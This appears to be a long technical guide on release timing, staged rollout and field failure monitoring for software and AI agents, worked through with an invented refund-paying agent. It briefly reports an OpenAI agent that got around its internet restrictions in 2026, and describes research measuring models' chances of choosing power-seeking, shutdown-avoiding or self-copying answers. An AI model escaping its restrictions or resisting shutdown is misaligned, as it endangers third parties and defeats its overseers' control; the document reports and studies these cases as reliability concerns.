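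At workshops with industry experts, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that a fault in a large project cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery as early in development, but they did not supply the data. NASA's Johnson Space Center found a much smaller increase for certain non-critical faults, which took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. The developers recorded their working time in minutes, as well as the phases in which each fault arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review, inspection or test by the number of faults it removed.

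| Where the fault arose | Median time in an early check | Median time in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant increase was for faults that arose in planning, which took a median of 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The most time-consuming requirements faults also seemed to take longer in later phases. One in ten took more than 42 minutes in a requirements review and more than 126 in system testing, but the times varied too much for the researchers to distinguish this increase from chance.

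The study is good evidence against a universal law that late fixes cost vastly more, but weaker evidence about c<sub>2</sub>, because its data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that older studies also reported steep increases before delivery, so finding none in their own data counts against the whole pattern. That argument is reasonable for programmers' time, but it does not cover costs that begin only at release, such as supporting customers and distributing the patch. The study is also limited because all 171 teams used the same disciplined development method and it did not separate severe faults from minor ones.

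Planners can also misuse Boehm's ratios by measuring the increase in cost from the wrong phase. The release formula compares the cost of a fix after release, c<sub>2</sub>, with its cost in testing, c<sub>1</sub>. In the NASA report's version of Boehm's figures, a requirements fault that costs 1 unit to fix immediately costs 50 in testing. If it cost 150 after release, c<sub>2</sub> would be only three times c<sub>1</sub>. A developer that used a ratio of 150 instead of 3 would test for far too long.

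For the invented agent's software, a ratio of 3 puts the release on day 32, with 20 faults left, and a ratio of 10 puts it on day 62, with about four left. The developer can't tell from the published evidence which ratio is right, but it could tell from its own repair records if they include the time spent on customer support and failed patches.

### Why aircraft cost more to correct than software

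For hardware, the cost of a late fix grows with the number of units already built. Suppose correcting a fault in an aircraft costs 1 million dollars for the redesign plus 200,000 dollars for each aircraft already built. The fix costs 3 million dollars if ten aircraft have been built and 61 million if 300 have. Each finished aircraft also spends time out of service.

The Pentagon bought F-35 fighters while flight testing was still finding faults, and later had to modify aircraft it had already paid for. The Air Force's late corrections to the F-22A were expensive for the same reason.

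A late software fix still has the redesign cost, but almost no cost per copy. Menzies and colleagues mention that Facebook sent out a new 1.5-gigabyte version of its program every day, in about 30 minutes. They add that some early decisions, such as the basic design of an aircraft carrier, may still be too expensive to change later, even when the applications that run on the carrier are easy to update.

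AI systems have a similar division. The developer of the invented agent can correct a payment limit or a line in its instructions within hours. A fault in the underlying model may need retraining, which takes longer and has less certain results, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra. A single average value of c<sub>2</sub> does not show this difference, so the developer should estimate separate costs for faults in the ordinary software and faults in the model.

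### What survives the National Research Council's objection

The National Research Council concluded that software reliability growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting how reliable a system will become, mainly because software often gets worse before it gets better, as some corrections introduce new defects. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the expected number of remaining faults can only fall towards zero. If a developer fits the model to data from a good month, it may predict a release date that proves too early after one bad fix. The panel said that models of this type often lead to poor decision rules for managing software in development, which would include rules for choosing a release date.

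The panel also objected to measuring reliability by time, because the same software can be more reliable under one operational profile than another. It preferred to predict faults from features of the code and the organisation that writes it, such as how often programmers change a file. One model based on which developers had worked together at Nortel located 58 per cent of failures in 20 per cent of the files. Such measures could help the invented agent's developer decide which parts of the payment software to test hardest. But they don't give a release date, and a language model has no such source files to examine. The panel also did not assume that results from one software project would hold for another.

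Even without bad fixes, the release date depends on the shape of the curve. Goel and Okumoto treat all faults as equally easy to find, whereas the Army's planning model, PM2, allows some to be much rarer than others. The next table compares the two models for the invented agent's software, with the same 100 faults and the same first-day discovery rate.

| Cost of a late fix | Goel-Okumoto curve | PM2 curve |
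|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Day 46, 10 faults left | Day 43, 32 faults left |
| $50,000 | Day 96, 0.8 faults left | Day 201, 9 faults left |

The two curves give the same release date when late fixes are cheap and different dates when late fixes are expensive. In both cases, they give different predictions of what users will receive.

These objections don't apply to comparing a day's cost with a day's saving, because that comparison doesn't need a curve. If a late fix costs 5,000 dollars, testing is worth its cost as long as testers find more than one new fault every two days. The developer can check this rate in recent test results. If bad fixes push the rate back above that level, the developer should keep testing.

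Seven new faults in two weeks is an average of one every two days, or 0.5 a day, but because of chance the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 a day. If each late fix costs 50,000 dollars, the threshold is one new fault in about 25 days. The developer would need 73 days without a new fault to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen below that threshold. The rule is therefore more useful for common faults that are cheap to fix than for rare, expensive ones.

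### Costs that fall on other people

Changing a hosted AI system's instructions often costs the developer about the same before release as after. If a late fix costs no more than an early one, then under the formula the best choice is to release the invented agent's software without testing. That would be reckless for a system that handles other people's money. The formula gives the wrong answer because it includes only the cost of the developer's own work.

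Some release models include costs beyond that of removing errors. *Software release policies with gain in reliability justifying the costs* adds a risk cost for failures, and Roy and Bagchi include lost reputation. But a developer loses reputation only when people notice the failure and know whom to blame, so a customer who is wrongly denied a refund and never complains costs the developer nothing.

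A time limit on the developer's responsibility has a similar effect. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* counts the cost of late fixes only until the warranty ends. Suppose the invented agent's developer pays for late fixes, at 5,000 dollars each, only in the first two weeks after release. The developer's cheapest release date then moves from day 46 to day 27, with 26 faults left instead of 10. About half of the 26 are found after the two weeks, when someone else has to pay for the fixes.

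The harm from a fault also grows with use, because a fault that needs only one fix can cause many failures first. IEEE suggests assuming that a failure recurs two to five times before the developer fixes its cause, depending on how mature the developer's methods are. An agent that handles many tasks can exceed that range. If a fault in the invented agent's software causes one wrong decision in 10,000 tasks, the agent handles 50,000 tasks a day, and a fix takes five days, the fault causes 25 wrong decisions.

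At 100 dollars each, those decisions cost customers 2,500 dollars per fault. Adding this cost to the formula raises the testing time it gives from zero to 37 days, even if a late fix costs the developer no more than an early one. A contract or law that made the developer compensate customers would have the same effect.

Other victims may have no connection with the product. An agent that gets around its internet restrictions, as one of OpenAI's did in 2026, could damage the computers of a company that never agreed to use it. Such harm belongs in c<sub>2</sub>, and also in c<sub>3</sub> if it can happen during testing. The developer is not well suited to estimate this harm alone, because it benefits from a low figure and may not know who the victims would be. An outside reviewer could set the figure, or at least check whether making it ten times higher changes the release date.

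### When a hard limit should replace the calculation

The developer may choose to pay any cost in the formula. That is reasonable for a late refund, which the shop can correct with an apology and some interest. It is harder to defend for a death or a permanent loss of privacy, because no later patch or payment restores what the victim had.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the invented agent's software contains a fault that would expose every customer's bank and identity records. The developer values the harm at $100 million, and testers would find this fault at the same rate as any other. Considering this fault alone, the cheapest plan is to test for 64 days and release with a 1 in 2,500 chance that the fault remains. If the initial chance were 1 in 10, the cheapest plan would be to test for 110 days, with the same 1 in 2,500 chance at release.

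The developer might accept that risk, but the customers whose records are at stake had no part in choosing it. The figures are also very uncertain. Nobody can measure a 1 in 100 chance that a particular unknown fault exists, and testers may be much slower to find a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. If they found it a tenth as fast, the cheapest plan would leave a risk ten times as large.

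A hard limit is better when a single failure could do grave, irreversible harm, especially to people who have not accepted the risk. The developer then decides what must be true before release and uses costs only to choose between plans that meet that condition. Limits also make people who would benefit from the product wait for it, and a developer that set one for every minor fault would never release anything. For most reversible faults, the cost calculation is the better guide.

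Testing alone may be too slow to show that a system meets the limit. To be 95 per cent confident that the invented agent pays the wrong person less than once in 100,000 tasks, the developer would need about 300,000 test tasks without such an error. The developer can meet the limit sooner by blocking changes of payee in the payment software. If the block isn't ready by the cheapest release date, the developer should delay the release or launch an agent that can recommend refunds but cannot pay them.

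## Set the size of each release stage and the conditions for moving on

A developer that launches short of its reliability goal has to reach it by fixing failures that customers encounter, so it must decide how many tasks they run before each batch of fixes. Suppose the invented agent launches after 2,000 test tasks, with a fix in place for every B-mode that testing found. Its MTBF is 156 tasks, and the growth plan calls for another 8,000 tasks to reach 250. If the developer divides those 8,000 tasks into stages instead of opening the agent to every customer at once, customers meet fewer failures, and the developer can stop when something goes badly wrong.

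### A week's delay costs more as use grows

Fix delay is the number of tasks run between finding a failure mode and installing its fix. The number of failures in that period depends on how many tasks customers run, though engineers usually think of the delay in days. At an MTBF of 156 tasks, the invented agent fails about 6 times in a week if customers run 1,000 tasks, and about 640 times if they run 100,000.

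ReliaSoft's *Continuous Reliability Growth Planning* also converts delays into test hours, in its case for product tests. In one example, a fix takes a week on average in all seven test phases. Because the team keeps adding test units and shifts, a week's delay equals 1,000 test hours at the beginning and 6,000 at the end. The product would reach its MTBF goal after 48,420 hours of testing if fixes were instant, but it takes 54,331 hours with the delays.

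The developer can turn this into a limit on use. If it will accept at most 20 failures during a one-week fix delay, the limit for the invented agent is about 3,100 tasks a week at an MTBF of 156 tasks and 5,000 at an MTBF of 250. To raise the limit, the developer has to fix faults faster, contain them while engineers work on them, or accept more failures.

A stage can also end before engineers have fixed the failure modes it revealed. If customers run 1,000 tasks a week and a fix takes a week, fixes for modes found in the last 1,000 tasks of a stage will miss the update at its end. If customers run 5,000 tasks a week, a 5,000-task stage will end before any fixes are ready. The developer then has to hold access at its current level until the fixes arrive, or widen it with known faults still in place.

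### Two stages for the invented agent

Suppose the developer divides the remaining 8,000 tasks into stages of 3,000 and 5,000 and installs all the fixes from each stage when that stage ends. Dividing the tasks in a stage by the MTBF gives the expected number of failures, and the PM2 formula gives the MTBF after each batch of fixes.

| Stage | Tasks | MTBF during the stage | Expected failures | MTBF after the fixes |
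|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 156 | 19 | 206 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 206 | 24 | 250 |

Customers encounter about 43 failures, compared with 51 if all fixes are held until the end and 38 if each is applied immediately. Four stages of 2,000 tasks would reduce the total to 41, so adding more stages soon stops being worth the extra updates. The exact split also matters little, since making the first stage 2,000 or 4,000 tasks long would add less than one failure.

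These figures assume that somebody notices every failure, which is unlikely, and that customers stop using the old version when a stage ends. If customers run another 1,000 tasks on that version in the week after the first stage, while engineers finish the fixes, they will encounter about six more failures.

### What a clean stage can rule out

The plan works for common failures because each stage produces enough of them to study. But a severe failure that occurs once in a million tasks has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tasks. If the developer then lets the agent handle 100,000 tasks a week, the first such failure will occur after about ten weeks on average.

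A stage with no grave failures still gives an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is p per task, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Tasks without a grave failure | Highest plausible rate | Grave failures in the next million tasks at that rate |
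|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when they wrote. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other evidence.

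Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked a question closer to the one a developer faces at the end of a stage: how long will a system that has not failed yet continue without failing? They assumed that failures arrive at random and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. After a failure-free period t<sub>0</sub>, the chance of getting through a further period t is then

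$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To establish an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe the system run that long without failing.

This is discouraging for a developer that hopes to widen access quickly. If the invented agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a grave failure, and the developer wants a 95 per cent chance that the next stage will have none either, that stage can be only about 530 tasks long. Each such stage would add a nineteenth to the total number of tasks completed, so the developer would need some 90 stages to reach a million. Its chance of getting through all 90 without a grave failure would be 1 per cent, the same as if it had opened access to everyone at once. Releasing in stages gives the developer a chance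 to stop before a second grave failure, but it does not make the first less likely.

Fixes weaken the evidence further. Littlewood and Strigini write that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the system for a long time afterward. The invented agent may get through 2,000 test tasks and 8,000 customer tasks without a grave failure, but by then it has had two updates. The version in the second stage has completed only 5,000 tasks, which rules out rates of grave failure above 1 in 1,700, and the version with the final fixes has completed none.

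### Using safe operation to justify more of it

Developers usually start with some reason to expect that a grave failure will not happen, because they have reviewed the design and tested the parts. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how regulators could build on that expectation for a new type of aircraft. The type might make perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about the 100 million to 1 billion flights it might eventually make. But at first regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass safely, the record supports another six months with a larger fleet.

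Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such a fleet may grow. The assessor has to supply one number, the prior probability P that the system is free of any fault that could cause the harm. If it does have such a fault, nobody knows the failure rate, so the method assumes whichever rate makes the prediction worst. Suppose the system has completed T tasks safely and the next stage is k times as long. The chance of getting through it safely is then at least the minimum, over all values of x between 0 and 1, of

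$$\frac{P+(1-P)x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)x}$$

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T tasks. A fault with a high failure rate would probably have shown itself already, and one with a very low rate will probably not show itself soon. The worst case is in between. When P is 0.9 and k is 5, it is a fault that causes a mishap about once in 2.7T tasks.

If the invented agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a grave failure, and the developer has good grounds for a prior of 0.9, the chance that the next 50,000 tasks will also be free of grave failures is at least 94 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 17 per cent for the same record, entirely because it assumes no prior knowledge. The next table uses Bishop and colleagues' results to show how large the next stage can be if the developer wants 95 per cent confidence.

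| Prior probability that the agent has no such fault | Largest next stage after 10,000 safe tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 50,000 tasks |
| 0.90 | 30,000 tasks |
| 0.82 | 10,000 tasks |
| 0.72 | 5,000 tasks |
| 0.50 | 2,000 tasks |

As with fix delay, growth in use shortens the time a stage lasts. A stage of 50,000 tasks lasts almost a year at 1,000 tasks a week and half a week at 100,000. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a company that runs five vehicles safely in factories or mines for two years and then adds ten a month. When production starts, the period that the record of safe operation can support falls to 10 months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months, which leaves more time to react to a problem.

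Bishop and colleagues are more cautious about cars on public roads. They don't expect anyone to believe that such a car has no dangerous faults, but a developer might be 80 per cent confident that it has at most about one accident per 100 million kilometres. If 90 per cent confidence in a period without accidents is enough, the developer can start with one car and increase to three and then nine in successive months. Bishop and colleagues trust this approximation only for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months of testing.

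The method requires that the system and the way people use it stay the same from the recorded period to the predicted one, unless the developer can show that a change does not make things worse. It also requires a record without mishaps, because after even one the system certainly has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think the second condition is reasonable early on, when an accident in a supposedly very safe car would be a serious warning. They say the method needs extending for later periods, when even a safe fleet will have occasional accidents.

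Later work has started to relax the ban on changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that count safe operation from before an update if there is reason to think the update is an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does something similar when a vehicle moves to a new setting. In its example, adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of cases in the new setting, down from 14 per cent in the old one. After 200 safe scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence from 0.84 to about 0.90, and further evidence from the old setting adds little. An AI developer that widens access usually faces the opposite change, because the new users make more unusual requests than the selected early users did, so it has less justification for counting its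 earlier record.

The greatest weakness is the prior. Bishop and colleagues list systems whose builders had every reason to be careful and were still badly wrong. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Even if a prior of 0.9 is accurate, one in ten of the systems that qualify for it has the fault, and customers who never agreed to that risk may be the ones who discover it.

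A prior that high is hard to justify for a language model, but Bishop and colleagues suggest that it may be plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as a device that brakes when it detects an obstacle. In the invented agent, the equivalent is the payment software's block on changes of payee. An engineer can inspect the block and test every path through it, so the developer could defend a prior of 0.9 for the claim that the agent cannot pay the wrong person while the block is on.

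### Forecasting from a small test to a large release

A developer can learn more from a small test by running each request many times. Language models' outputs vary between runs, so a request that the invented agent handles correctly once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger release.

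Jones and colleagues make the forecast by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extending it. They plot −log(−log p) against log n, where p is the probability level that only one request in n exceeds, because this gives roughly a straight line for large n.

Suppose the developer of the invented agent finds that one request in 100 has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong payment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 per cent chance. The logarithm of p has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one request in 10,000 will have at least a 4.6 per cent chance of a wrong payment, and one in 100,000 at least a 13 per cent chance. The agent might make no wrong payments in a single pass through the 1,000 test requests, but under this forecast some customers' requests will trigger them regularly.

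Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main tests of the worst request, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten.

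Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

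These results are evidence that rare behaviour in a language model is at least partly predictable, but they do not yet cover the increase in scale from testing to release at a large AI company. Jones and colleagues tested releases at most 1,000 times as large as the sample, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would cost too much. They drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, so they did not study the effect of new kinds of user or of attackers who adapt to the model. Measuring small probabilities by repetition is also expensive, though their main experiments avoided this by reading the probability of a specific answer directly from the model.

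A bad forecast gives the developer of the invented agent a good reason not to widen access, but a favorable one is a weaker reason to widen it, because about a third of the forecasts were too low even when the requests came from the same source. The developer can improve the forecast by repeating it in each stage on requests from real customers.

### Conditions to widen, hold or withdraw

The developer should write down the conditions for moving on before each stage begins, because people who have worked towards a launch for months will find reasons to continue with it. *Safe Software Deployment* (CISA, FBI and ACSC, 2024), guidance from US and Australian security agencies, recommends written playbooks that include acceptable error rates, what staff should do when errors exceed them, and who takes over. It also recommends releasing to the company's own staff first, then to a small number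 of customers, and having an automatic way to halt the release.

*Creating a Production Launch Plan* (Warner, Shipitsyn and Quinito, 2019) describes similar planning at Google, where a launch may have stages that let the team pause, stabilise the product and check it before going on. It advises deciding in advance what to do if users arrive too fast, including whether the team will be able to slow them down. It also warns of a point of no return, after which cancelling a launch is impractical. Developers should identify that point and put their strictest check before it.

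The next table sets conditions for the invented agent's first stage of 3,000 tasks, in which the plan expects 19 failures.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Widen to the second stage | No more than 25 failures, none of them grave; the mix of requests is as planned; engineers have installed and checked the fixes |
| Hold at the present size | 26 to 35 failures, or a different mix of requests, or incomplete records, or fixes not ready |
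| Withdraw and return refunds to staff | One grave failure, or 36 failures at any point in the stage, or a containment measure that stops working |

Chance affects these decisions, so the developer should calculate how often the limits will lead to a wrong one. If the agent's MTBF is 156 tasks, as planned, it has a 92 per cent chance of staying within 25 failures. If the fixes made during testing achieved nothing and the MTBF is still 100, that chance is 21 per cent. Lowering the limit to 22 reduces the 21 per cent to 8 per cent, but an agent that is on plan will then exceed the limit 22 per cent of the time. An agent on plan would reach 36 failures less than once in 1,000 such stages, so the limit for withdrawal is unlikely to stop a sound release.

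A longer stage separates good agents from bad ones more reliably. With 6,000 tasks and a limit of 48 failures, an agent on plan passes 94 per cent of the time, while one with an MTBF of 100 passes only 6 or 7 per cent of the time. But the extra 3,000 tasks expose customers to about 19 more failures. If the developer can get the same information from further testing with its own staff, it should do that first.

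The condition on the mix of requests is needed because a stage of mostly routine requests would make the agent look better than it is. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about small trials of cars, since one test vehicle cannot visit all the regions where the fleet will eventually drive. The developer should choose early customers who resemble the later ones as closely as possible, or stay at the current stage until it has enough disputed requests to judge the agent.

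The developer must be able to withdraw the agent, so it must keep staff who can handle refunds without it. If it dismisses them after a good first week, it can no longer go back. It should also practise the switch back to staff before it needs to make it. CISA, FBI and ACSC advise companies to rehearse their emergency plans and, after going back to an old version, to check that it works.

### Why updates need stages too

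A developer may release its product carefully and then send every later change to all its customers at once. CrowdStrike, a US company whose security software runs on other companies' computers, showed the danger of this. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update reconfigured its software to collect data on possible new methods of attack. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts.

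Withdrawing a bad update does little for machines that have already installed it and can't stay running long enough to receive a correction. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update. The company's remedies included better checks on the content of updates and, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* (2024), releasing this type of update in stages and letting customers control when they receive it.

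Even a tiny first stage will catch a fault this common. If an update crashes only one machine in ten, a trial on 50 machines has a better than 99 per cent chance of revealing it, and the trial only needs to last as long as a restart takes. Security companies have good reason to hurry, because attackers use new methods while customers wait for protection. CISA, FBI and ACSC accept that urgent security fixes may need to go out faster than routine changes. But a one-hour stage delays protection very little and would have spared most of CrowdStrike's customers.

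Small changes to AI systems also need a staged release. Editing one line of the invented agent's instructions can alter its behaviour, even if the change may seem minor to the developer. If the agent handles 100,000 tasks a week, it makes about 600 decisions an hour. An edit that accidentally made it refuse every refund would affect all 600 in the first hour, or about six if the developer first sent the edit to 1 per cent of requests. The developer could then restore the old instructions within minutes. The first hour provides almost no evidence about rarer faults, so the update also needs a longer stage with the same written conditions as the original release.

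### How AI companies have staged their releases

Many people in AI still treat OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, as a precedent for staged release. OpenAI announced the model in February but published only the smallest version because it was worried about misuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI said it was considering factors including evidence of misuse and how soon others could build a similar model, but it set no numerical condition for moving to the next stage. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so nobody could measure total use. Each stage also introduced a more capable model, so a stage with few reported problems was weak evidence about the next one.

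In 2026, companies more often released a single model to a few users first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly for defensive security work. OpenAI announced in September that a limited set of organisations would get GPT-6 Astra first, followed over the next few days by paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. The model's strongest hacking capabilities were limited to trusted testers. Business Today reported in October that Google had restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon.

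These restrictions reduced the number of people who could misuse the models, which was probably their main purpose, but they fall short of a growth plan. None of the three companies appears to have published how many tasks its early users ran, how often the model failed per task, or what result would have stopped the company from widening access. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute did publish test results for Astra, but those came from simulated attacks and don't give the failure rate in ordinary use. The companies may have set conditions without publishing them, but outsiders can't check whether they kept to them.

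A few days between the first users and the general release is enough time to catch a fault as common as CrowdStrike's, but not to correct a fault in the model itself. OpenAI took nearly two months to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had cancelled before release, and a widely used model could run a huge number of tasks in that time. A company that widens access within days therefore depends on containing such faults.

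Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. It can delete its own copy, but it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded, and it has no reliable count of their tasks or failures. The model therefore has to be safe for all future use, and a record of safe operation helps least in showing that. Bishop and colleagues found that 95 per cent confidence in a future 100 times as long as the record requires a prior of about 0.95, so nearly all the confidence has to exist before the first task. A developer can still run its stages on a hosted version and publish the weights afterward. But it should then judge whether the model is safe without the account limits, monitoring and payment blocks that protected people during those stages, because anyone who runs a copy can leave them out.

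## Monitor the field and estimate what has been missed

The staged plan for the invented agent leaves 8,000 of its 10,000 tasks to customers, so most of what the developer learns depends on people noticing failures and reporting them. The plan assumes they always do, but in practice they will miss some failures and not report others. The developer therefore needs a system for collecting reports and an estimate of how many failures go unreported.

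### The reporting loop

Engineers usually track failures with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Somebody reports a failure, an engineer looks for its cause, the team installs a fix, and the report stays open until further use has shown whether the fix worked. Pan and colleagues recommend the same loop for AI systems. The next table shows what the invented agent's developer might record about one wrong refusal.

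| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2, with the instructions of 3 March | Keeps evidence about different versions apart |
| Exposure | Task 41,207 on this version | Turns a count of failures into a rate |
| Conditions | Disputed request, sent on the last afternoon | Lets engineers reproduce the failure |
| Severity | Serious: the agent refused a valid refund of 180 dollars | Decides how urgent the fix is |
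| Cause | The agent used the order date instead of the delivery date | Groups the failure with others like it |
| Fix | Date check added to the payment software on 12 March | Allows a comparison of failure rates before and after |

The record should also give the dates when the failure happened, when somebody noticed it and when an engineer received the report. A developer that records only the last date can't tell whether delays come from its engineers or its customers.

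For AI agents, Pan and colleagues want a log that links each task to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it had, any human intervention and any effect outside the system. An engineer can then use the log to reconstruct a failure. But the log may record thousands of tasks a day, and nobody is likely to open the entry for a failed task until something draws attention to it.

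### Faults, failures and reports

A developer can be unaware of a fault because it hasn't caused a failure yet, because it caused one that nobody noticed, or because the person who noticed didn't tell anyone able to fix it.

Whether a fault causes a failure depends on what users do. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) studied the events that turned faults into failures in a large operating system during its first two years in the field, and found that the mix of events changed over time. The behaviour of the invented agent's customers will probably change too, so a low failure count in November reveals little about faults that appear only when customers make requests about unwanted Christmas presents.

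Whether anyone notices an error depends on what the people affected can see. A customer who knows the shop's policy may recognise a wrong refusal, but one who doesn't may accept it. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained apparent AI errors, including references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation. A reader could catch those only by looking up the sources.

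Reports also get lost. Suppose a customer complains that the agent wrongly refused a refund, and the shop's staff pay it. The developer has no record of the failure unless the staff pass the complaint on.

These losses compound. If people notice 40 per cent of the agent's failures and half of those reach the developer, the developer learns of one failure in five.

### What one report in five does to the growth plan

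Suppose a failure mode causes failures at a rate of λ per task and each failure has a chance q of reaching the developer. Reports then arrive at a rate of qλ, and the chance of receiving none in t tasks is

$$e^{-q\lambda t}$$

This equals the chance of receiving no reports in qt tasks if people reported every failure. If people report one failure in five, the invented agent's 8,000 staged tasks give the developer as much information as 1,600 fully reported ones. Staff checked every decision in the 2,000 test tasks, so those still count in full. The total is equivalent to 3,600 tasks, and the planning formula gives an MTBF of 186 tasks instead of 250.

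To reach 250, the developer would need 40,000 field tasks. Even if engineers installed each fix immediately, customers would encounter about 191 failures along the way instead of 38.

Missing reports also make the conditions for widening access too easy to meet. The agent was to pass its first stage of 3,000 tasks if it had no more than 25 failures. If it performs as planned, it will have about 19 failures and the developer will hear of four. If the fixes made during testing had no effect, it will have 30 failures and the developer will hear of six. The agent would easily pass in both cases, even though 30 failures is over the limit. To reach the withdrawal limit of 36 reports, it would have to fail about once every 17 tasks.

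The developer might also mistake the reports for a complete count. It would then calculate an MTBF of about 780 tasks for an agent whose true MTBF is 156, and conclude that the agent had passed its goal before the first stage ended.

### Failures that nobody has a reason to report

The calculation so far has assumed that failures of every mode are equally likely to be reported, which is optimistic. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund has a reason to complain, but one who is overpaid doesn't. Suppose wrong refusals and overpayments each make up half of the agent's initial B-mode intensity, and customers report 40 per cent of the wrong refusals and none of the overpayments. The average reporting rate is then still one in five at first.

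| Failures that customers report | MTBF after 8,000 field tasks | MTBF after 40,000 field tasks | Highest MTBF reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 250 | 320 | 357 |
| One in five, for every mode | 186 | 250 | 357 |
| 40 per cent of wrong refusals, no overpayments | 179 | 202 | 217 |

With unequal reporting, the agent never reaches its goal, because testing found the modes behind half of the overpayments and customers' reports will never reveal the rest, however much the agent is used. The reports would also overstate the improvement. Over 40,000 field tasks, reports of failures from B-modes would fall by 53 per cent but the failures themselves by only 27 per cent, because the developer would be fixing the modes that people complain about.

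Less extreme differences also cause harm, because extra reports about a well-known mode don't make up for missing reports about an obscure one, which can then go undiscovered for a long time. Rare modes are especially likely to be obscure, since each customer encounters them at most once and may dismiss the failure as a glitch. An engineer who receives a single report and can't reproduce the failure may close the case.

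### Looking for failures without waiting for reports

The developer can estimate the share of failures that customers don't report by checking a random sample of decisions itself. Checking 2,000 decisions at two minutes each would take 67 hours. With an MTBF of 156 tasks, the sample would contain about 13 failures. If customers had reported three of those 13, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reported share would run from 5 to 54 per cent. The interval is wide, but it rules out the assumption that customers report every failure. The sample also gives an estimate of the MTBF that doesn't depend on customer reports, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 90 to 289 tasks.

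An automatic checker could review every decision. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good decisions. In 1,000 tasks at launch, it would flag about five failures and 20 good decisions, which staff could review in 50 minutes. If it caught failures independently of what customers report, the share of failures reaching the developer would rise from 20 to 84 per cent, and the MTBF after 8,000 staged tasks would be 241, close to the original plan. Independence is an optimistic assumption if the checker is a language model, because it may misread the same requests as the agent.

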